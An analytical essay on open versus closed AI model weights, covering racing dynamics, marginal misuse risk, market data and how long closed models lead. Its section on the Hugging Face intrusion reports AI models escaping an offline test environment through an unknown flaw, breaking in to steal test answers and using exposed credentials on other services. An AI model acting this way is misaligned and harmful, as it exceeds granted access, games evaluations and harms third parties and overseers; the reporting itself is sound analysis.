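Keeping the weights secret also did not guarantee that only the chosen organisations used Mythos. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to the preview, according to SOFX (2026).

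### Openness and racing

Some defenders of secrecy worry less about criminals than about developers, who may neglect safety if they are racing each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). For example, a developer with a one-year lead could spend six months on a safety measure and still finish first. If openness had cut that lead to two months, the same measure would let a rival overtake it, and the rival might skip the measure.

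Bostrom applied this argument to openness about source code and scientific methods, and possibly about how capable a developer's systems are. He thought openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good on balance. He also expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial, because more people can use what developers publish. But he worried about the period when someone is close to building AI far more powerful than today's.

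The argument works only if the leading developer would use its lead to improve safety. Anthropic did this to some extent with Mythos, holding back public access to that class of model for two months and adding filters before it released Fable 5. But secrecy has not given any developer a comfortable lead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their best models closed and are still close in capability.

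*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies a different kind of openness, using a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins without disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

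Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, meaning the chance of avoiding disaster, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The other team has no reason to lower its safety to win as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

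Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, choose μ/2*e*, capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *c*/(1 + *e*), also capped at 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
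|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. In every row, danger is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Real developers know roughly how good their own models are, though, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about rivals' capabilities raises the danger in three rows, makes no difference in one and lowers it in another, where the teams are not bitter enemies and capability varies little.

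This model concerns knowledge of rivals' progress, such as test scores and announcements, and doesn't consider whether anyone can copy weights or code. Closed developers publish their test scores on the day they release an AI system, so in practice closed development does little to keep rivals ignorant of their progress. The model also leaves out the possibility that the teams agree to slow down together. The marchers in San Francisco wanted such an agreement, and each company would need to know what the others were doing before it could trust one.

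### Marginal risk

Evidence that criminals use open models does not by itself show that publishing them does harm, because the criminals might have managed without them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models, search engines and ordinary software.

They propose six steps. An analyst should first say exactly who might attack whom and how, then establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst should then assess the evidence that open models add to the harm, estimate how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

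Kapoor and colleagues compared this list with earlier studies of dangers ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found that most of the studies had left out several steps. In two assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and victims had few defences.

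The judgement on software flaws dates from early 2024, long before any model could do what Mythos did. The method still works, but the answer depends on which models exist when a developer publishes, so each release needs a new assessment.

An open model also adds less risk if a similar one is already available. An article in Lawfare makes this point about hacking. An independent evaluation found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models of only two months earlier on structured cybersecurity tasks. But it was not as good at finding and exploiting flaws, the ability that worried Anthropic about Mythos.

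### What attackers used in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software built for security testers, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without the owner's permission.

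The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. But the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed.

AI can do a lot of harm just by making existing kinds of attack cheaper. Suppose that breaking into a small company earns a criminal $500 on average. If the work takes $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time, the attack isn't worth doing. If a model can do it for $50 of computing, attacking every company with the same weakness becomes profitable.

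Open models add to this harm, but the NCSC's account suggests that attackers without them would often turn to resold access to closed models. The agency did not say how many attacks relied on each, so nobody can calculate the marginal risk of open models from its report. Resold access also shows that a closed model's safeguards do not keep every criminal out. The Decoder notes that AI companies already have records of people trying to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. The companies can at least close those accounts once they find them.

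The NCSC's annual report provides stronger evidence against open weights. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models for their intelligence work instead of developing their own from scratch. This retraining is much easier with the weights, and a closed developer could see and stop a customer who tried it through an API. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

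A developer might lower the marginal risk of an open model by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Much of the model's hacking ability would probably remain, because that ability comes partly from general programming skill, as Anthropic found with Mythos. Other people with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

### The poor record of security by secrecy

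Many security specialists distrust protection that relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, as long as the key remains secret. The phone industry ignored this advice when it relied on a secret design for A5/1, the cipher that protected mobile calls in Europe. Researchers reconstructed the design in 1999 and soon showed that an ordinary computer could break it. The American government chose its current standard cipher, AES, through a public competition in which specialists tried to break each other's entries.

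The comparison with ciphers is a good reason to let outsiders attack a company's filters and report the weaknesses, and it counts against hidden safeguards like the one in Fable 5. It is a weaker reason to publish weights. Publishing a cipher's design exposes mistakes that its makers can correct, but publishing a model that is good at hacking gives everyone that ability. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) similarly argues that disclosing a software flaw usually helps because the maker can issue a fix, whereas many harms from AI have no quick fix.

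Mythos's discoveries don't favour either side. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux are open-source, so anyone could read their code, yet the flaws Mythos found had survived for as long as 27 years. Public code lets outsiders find mistakes, but somebody has to look. The projects' maintainers then repaired the flaws quickly, helped by a closed model.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 a closed developer's own models broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an AI system carried out from start to finish. The system entered through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend. At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible.

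Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and another was a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off its usual filters. The test ran on computers that were supposed to have no direct internet connection.

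The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them from its database. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), OpenAI's staff did not know about this for several days. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Anthropic's models had been involved in similar incidents, according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026).

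Closed weights did not prevent this harm, because no outsider had misused the models. The open letter had warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Here the prototype's existence was secret, and Hugging Face had to investigate an attacker it could not have known about. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

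Publishing the prototype's weights would not have prevented the attack either, and would have let many other people run it without filters. Perrigo reports that many observers thought open models were three to six months behind and feared worse attacks once they caught up. The incident is a better argument for outside checks on how companies test their models than for open weights. Bostrom's distinction is useful here because openness about safety measures would have let others examine the test setup without giving anyone a model to copy.

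The investigation exposed a different problem with closed models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company.

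According to Hugging Face's disclosure, an existing AI-assisted alarm system caught the attack, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, helped to reconstruct what had happened. Perrigo instead writes that Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose a capable model in advance that they can run themselves.

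Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that several security researchers had already complained about filters on Anthropic's models blocking defensive work. In this case, filters restricted the defender, while the attacker operated without any.

Closed developers have responded by easing restrictions for people they have vetted. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now gives approved security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocked requests. Such a scheme can help defenders without giving attackers the weights, but only if the defenders apply before they need access and the company accepts them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the intrusion.

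## How much people can build on closed models

Konwinski and Brooks warned that outsiders can build on the best models only with the owners' permission. How much this limits outsiders depends on their work. People whose products send requests to a model can get most of what they need from an API. People who adapt models to particular jobs get much less, and scientists who study models' inner workings get almost nothing.

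### Products that call a model

A company that wants software to answer its customers' emails can get good answers at an affordable price through an API, without buying computers or hiring people to run a model. But the supplier controls the price and the model.

Many businesses also pay a host to run open models, but they can switch to another host that offers the same model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on the OpenRouter marketplace. Only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5, while Anthropic, Amazon and Google sold Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices.

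Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took in 96% of the revenue. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, while open models cost $0.23. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. But they were used 63 to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores.

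In some cases the open model was better and cheaper than the closed one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and 52% on a programming test, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and 46%. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 still received far more use.

To estimate what such choices cost customers, Nagle and Yue took each closed model used on OpenRouter in each week of that summer and looked for an open model that scored higher on a standard test and cost less. Where they found one, they assumed all the closed model's traffic moved to it, and multiplied the number of tokens by the difference in price. Customers would have saved between 57% and 80% of their spending, depending on the test and on how one chooses among suitable open models, with a middle estimate of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue put the whole market for such services at $35.1 billion in 2025, and 70.6%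 of that is $24.8 billion.

This figure is very rough. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. The $35.1 billion comes from a survey-based estimate of $8.6 billion for the first half of the year and an assumption of exponential growth. Other ways of measuring the market give savings of up to $48.3 billion. Eastwood points out in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that none of these totals includes the cost of switching.

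Some of the savings also have little to do with openness, because customers could have moved to a newer, cheaper closed model. Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market if those models had not existed, because many could have found a cheap closed substitute.

Most of the saving, whatever its true size, would have come out of the revenue of closed developers, who say they need that money to pay for the next model. The customers in this calculation could have used a suitable open model but didn't. Closed development did not stop them from building anything, though it may have made their products more expensive.

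### Why people paid more

Nagle told Eastwood that companies stay with closed models for some good reasons and some mistaken ones. A company that has built its software around one model has to rewrite and retest it for another, which may cost more than it saves in the short run. A closed supplier may also find it easier to satisfy a customer's lawyers and regulators. Some companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public, when they can run the model on their own servers without the data leaving the company.

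Nagle and Yue add that standard tests may miss qualities that matter to a business, such as how often a model invents facts. Some customers may also not have noticed that a better open model exists. Nagle and Yue could not measure how much each reason mattered.

A survey of developers suggests that the difficulty of running open models limits their use more than their quality does. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most about the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

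Taboga argues that few buyers of AI services can turn published weights into a working service, because doing so takes machine-learning staff, expensive chips, and systems for testing and monitoring. The rest benefit from open weights only if another company runs the model for them.

### How the shares changed in 2026

Closed models did not keep their large lead in use. Those of the four leading American developers still had 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026, so nearly all of the fall to 23% that Taboga measured came that year. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the split at 30.9% closed and 69.1% open (Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*). The two counts are compatible because Taboga left out the closed models of smaller developers and Tunguz counted only models named in OpenRouter's data.

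According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, Mozilla reported that open models handled about a third of tokens in late 2025. This fits between the fifth that Nagle and Yue found in mid-2025 and the majority in mid-2026. Combining Mozilla's figure with Nagle and Yue's 4% share of revenue would be a mistake, because the revenue figure is from mid-2025.

Spending has shifted to open models more slowly than use has, because open models are cheap. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter, and publishes open models' shares of both use and spending there. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, and a later Vercel report covers July. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from Banyan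 Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

| Service and period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 times |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | 6 times |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 times |
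| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | 8 times |

The last column follows from the two before it. If open models have a share *t* of tokens and a share *s* of spending, the average closed token costs [(1 − *s*)/(1 − *t*)] ÷ [*s*/*t*] times as much as the average open one. For September this is (0.77/0.29) ÷ (0.23/0.71), or about 8. If that price ratio stayed the same, open models would have to handle about 89% of all tokens to receive half the spending.

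People disagree about whether open or closed models are winning partly because some count tokens and others count dollars. Dollars are probably the better measure of how much customers value a model. Tokens are probably the better measure of how much work it does, but an imperfect one, because some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same task.

### What the marketplaces leave out

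OpenRouter and Vercel attract people who like to change models. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in their figures, as Tunguz notes about OpenRouter. Free offers also distort the counts. Isshiki (一色) calculated in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 4.9 trillion tokens to 115 trillion in the year to early September 2026. Two of the ten most popular models that week were free. Traffic to the leading model, from the Chinese company Tencent, had almost quintupled in seven days.

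A few heavy users can also account for much of the growth in open-model use. In June, open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only about one in eight of its large business customers ran an open model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, can see what more than 70,000 American businesses buy. In September, 43.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. Ramp's *Why low-cost AI models haven’t slowed down American AI companies* explains that the businesses turning to cheap open models were mostly growing quickly and were also spending more on closed American models, so they were adding open models rather than replacing closed ones.

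Some open models also run where neither marketplace records their use, on a company's own computers or at specialist hosts. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise", and nobody can say with confidence what share of all AI use goes to open models. There is much better evidence that customers who can switch easily moved a lot of work to open models in 2026, while still spending most of their money on closed ones.

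### Switching and contracts

The same data help test for the hold-up problem, in which a supplier raises its price after a customer has built a product around its model. According to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, three out of four teams that used a model on Vercel's gateway had switched to another within a month of that model's peak. Six in ten of those that switched chose a model from a different developer.

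Even Anthropic, the gateway's largest supplier, could not rely on customers to stay. It took 64% of all spending in August, but Clubic reports that its share was about 32% in the November edition of Vercel's report. If Vercel measured spending the same way in both reports, Anthropic lost half its share in a couple of months. When customers cut back on Claude Fable 5 in August, they often moved to Anthropic's own Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, so Anthropic kept their business at a lower price.

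Ramp's economist has heard from businesses that customers have more bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic in contract negotiations. This is hearsay, and it probably describes large buyers best, since 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on the two companies. A small business usually has to accept the standard terms.

Clubic warns that people use a gateway because it makes switching easy. Taboga describes customers who would find switching much harder because they have given an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, access to their databases and software, set up its permissions, and written tests around one model's behavior. But he found that a large enough price difference can outweigh these obstacles. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and, according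 to its chief executive, saved millions.

So far there is little sign of widespread hold-up among businesses that only send requests to a model. Competition between closed developers protects these businesses, and so do open models. Krikorian's worry about the software around the model is about customers who use agents, and the gateway figures do not describe those customers well.

### Adapted models

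Some developers need to change a model, not only send it requests. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, distinguish four ways to do this: fine-tuning, adapters, quantising and merging. An adapter adds a small trainable part and leaves the weights unchanged. Quantising stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory, and merging combines the weights of several models. API customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model, but they can't quantise it to fit on a phone or merge it with another.

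Wei and colleagues collected the records of all 2.56 million models on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026. They traced which models came from which and found about 244,000 fine-tuned models, 270,000 adapters, 125,000 quantised models and 14,000 merged ones. A quantised copy has no new abilities, and the records don't show how many of the other models are used. Brooks's counts of modified models have the same limitation.

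Most of this work starts from a few models. The largest connected family contains 44% of all the models in the network and includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and an early Qwen. Wei and colleagues also measured whether people build on adapted models or go back to the originals. For each adapted model, they counted the new models that appeared in the next 90 days. Let *X* be the number that built on the adapted model but not its parent, *Z* the number that built on the parent but not the adapted model, and *Y* the number that built on both. The index is

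(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*).

The index runs from −1, when everyone builds on the parent model, to 1, when everyone builds on the adapted version. Its average over 29,286 models was −0.53. If nobody had built on both, that would correspond to about three in four new models starting from the parent.

Wei and colleagues conclude that open access can coexist with strong concentration. The index probably overstates this somewhat, because a popular parent attracts so many new models that almost any single descendant scores close to −1. Still, the result differs from the MATLAB contests, where each entrant refined the latest winner. People who adapt AI models mostly refine the same few originals in separate directions. They depend on the large companies that publish those originals, and some of those companies, including Alibaba, have begun to keep their newest models closed.

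Businesses use adapted models. Fireworks, which hosts open models, told its customers in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for their customised models, according to Lambert. OpenRouter's total traffic in early September was about 16 trillion a day. The dates differ, and Lambert treats startups' figures as partly marketing. But if Fireworks is roughly right, adaptation is a large part of what people do with open weights. Nagle and Yue excluded it from their study, so they probably underestimate the value of open models in this respect.

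The legal AI company Harvey fine-tuned Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 and tested it on 100 legal tasks. Tunguz reports in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* that the share it completed in full rose from 11% to 15%, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Opus. The one-point gap between Kimi and Opus could easily be luck, and 15% is a low score, but running the whole set cost $84 with Kimi and $954 with Opus. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained Kimi K2.5 further to produce its own model, Composer.

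Contract terms matter more for this kind of work than for ordinary products. Cursor's Composer competes with the big developers' coding models, so training it on Claude's answers would have risked breaking Anthropic's ban on building rival models. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under a licence that allows free copying and broad reuse.

Mozilla's report opens with three groups from outside the software business that, Krikorian writes, could not have rented what they built. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and training code.

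He is right about the cassava model, since an API needs an internet connection. The Māori broadcaster might have rented a speech service if anyone had sold a good one, but the communities would then have lost control of their recordings. None of the three projects needed a frontier model, and the Swiss consortium trained its own model. The projects are better evidence of what people gain by owning a model than of what OpenAI or Anthropic prevents by keeping its weights secret.

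Openness may also bring a slower benefit. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that even partly open models help other firms build skills, cut costs and perhaps compete with the leaders. An API customer learns to use a model but not to run or train one. This argument is theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured how much those skills are worth.

### Research into how models work

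An API is enough for some research. Scientists can ask a closed model thousands of questions and count its mistakes, or compare its behaviour under different instructions, but they cannot see the computation that produces its answers.

Suppose a scientist wants to know whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. With the weights, the scientist can run the model on tests and on ordinary requests, record the numbers that pass through its layers, and look for a pattern that appears only during tests. The scientist can then suppress that pattern and rerun the tests. If the model now behaves worse, it was probably responding to being tested. Through an API, the scientist can only compare the answers and guess. The developer's staff can do the full experiment, but outsiders cannot check their result.

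Rapid change makes even the simpler research hard to repeat. If customers abandon a model within weeks, its owner has little commercial reason to keep it running for the months or years in which other scientists might want to check a finding. Nagle and Yue, who matched model names across several websites, also found that some undated names refer to different versions at different times. A paper that gives only such a name doesn't identify which version it tested.

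Safeguards also make it harder to measure what a closed model can do. According to Mozilla, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together with the fallback models that answer blocked requests. This is a sensible way to measure what customers get, but each score is for a system of several models and filters. A scientist who wants to know what Fable itself can do needs a version without the filters, which only Anthropic can provide.

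Open weights solve most of these problems, but scientists often still cannot learn how a model acquired its knowledge. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Swiss model is more useful for this, and Nvidia has published training data and methods for some of its Nemotron models.

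Computing power is a further limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than most university departments can run. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, many of the scientists who complain about secrecy would still have to rent a computer large enough to run it, though they could choose where to rent and could examine the model's internals.

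### Who can work around a closed model

Most businesses can build on AI even though the best models are closed. If a cheap open model does the job, it hardly matters to them that the best model is secret, and in 2026 many moved their routine work to open models. Others want the newest closed model or the support that comes with it, and pay about eight times as much per token. The higher price doesn't prevent them from building, and it may be worth paying for difficult work. Customers can also lose access or find that the terms have changed, but the gateway figures suggest that many of them could replace their supplier within weeks.

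People who need to alter a model, use it offline or keep their data on their own computers cannot use most closed models. They can use open ones instead, so they lose the difference in quality between the best open model they can run and the best closed one.

How much closed models limit scientists depends on what they study. Someone studying how language models in general store facts can use an open model. But someone trying to find out why Fable 5 in particular gives a dangerous answer, or whether Anthropic's account of it is correct, can't use an open model instead, because even an equally capable one is a different model. These scientists lose the most from closed development, and there are too few of them to have much effect on any measure of token use or spending.

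## How long a closed lead lasts

People who cannot use a closed model, or don't want to depend on one, have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. The closed lead is the time between the two releases. Estimates range from about two to ten months, mostly because people measure it differently.

### Counting points and counting days

One way to measure a closed lead is to subtract the best open model's score on a test from the best closed model's score on the same day. Another is to count the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

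Score gaps are hard to interpret because every test has its own scale. On 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and five points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the Intelligence Index gap at six points at the end of April. But Artificial Analysis changes the tests behind the index between versions, so some of the narrowing may come from the new tests.

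Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead in days using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. He counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A figure from release day therefore shows the lead at its shortest.

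The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. For an organisation that won't use Chinese models, the closed lead is therefore about six months instead of three. Raschka's figures for earlier releases range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Intelligence Index and finds a lag of nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. One good or bad release can change the estimate by months, which is a reason to average over a longer period.

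### Four months or seven

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the closed frontier and scored eight points lower. Its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months and about seven points.

The 2026 gaps of four months and eight points are inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of eight points takes about 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). To rise eight points in four months, the frontier would have to gain 24 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year.

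Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a likely range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, with a range of 150.8 to 161.4. Gemini was probably the better model, but the ranges overlap so much that Kimi could easily count as having caught up under this rule.

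Epoch AI's average lag grows from four months to six if an open model counts as caught up only when its best-estimate score is higher than the closed model's. The remaining one-month disagreement is within the margin of error, since Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9.4 months. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores, and six or seven is a better estimate of how long open models took to catch up.

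### Measuring by the length of tasks

Mozilla reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from a different kind of test. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people need for the same work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months and that of open models every 3.9 months.

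A lead of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as open models can. If both trends continued, open models would close that gap in about 11 months (0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5)) and then overtake. This seems unlikely, because the help followers can get from a leader's answers and published results runs out as they draw level. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also rose slightly between its two studies. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

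### Why the answer depends on the test and the user

Open models trail closed ones by less on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and warns that its estimate of the lag may therefore be too short. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was about six months behind the frontier, and at least four, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Raschka's method gives a lag of 95 days for the same model.

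The lead also varies by subject. When K3 appeared, it took first place in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it, so closed models had no lead there. But in professional knowledge work graded by experts, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind.

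Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found two different leads for closed models in cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long projects. AISI's internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had shown gaps of 6 to 10 months.

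A lag of four months can still leave a wide gap in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, but some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen came in April, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the lag for the next version, GLM-5.3.

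All of these figures apply only if somebody else runs the open model. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's recommended setup for K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. People who want to run a model on their own computer have to wait longer for a small one to reach the same level. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

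### The same months count for both sides

If an open model matches a closed one after four months, builders who need an open model with that ability have to wait that long. During those months, the closed model's developer faces no free equivalent, and defenders with access to the closed model have time to repair their software before criminals can download something similar. A shorter lead is better for builders but worse for the developer and the defenders.

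Defenders of secrecy sometimes say that it hardly hurts builders because open models soon catch up. If so, secrecy also protects little revenue and gives little time for repairs. Critics who say secrecy is futile because rivals catch up within months have to accept that most builders lose only those months.

The invented $1 billion model that needed a five-month lead to break even shows how much the measurement of the lead matters. The model would lose $400 million with a three-month lead and make $400 million with a seven-month lead, and current estimates fall on both sides of five months. A real developer can keep earning after a rival catches up, so its profits depend less on the length of the lead.

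Some builders lose more than a few months. A business that uses only open models is always several months behind a competitor that uses the best closed ones, because the frontier keeps moving while the open models catch up. If customers choose whichever product works best, the business may lose them each time a better closed model comes out, and a later open model may not bring them back.

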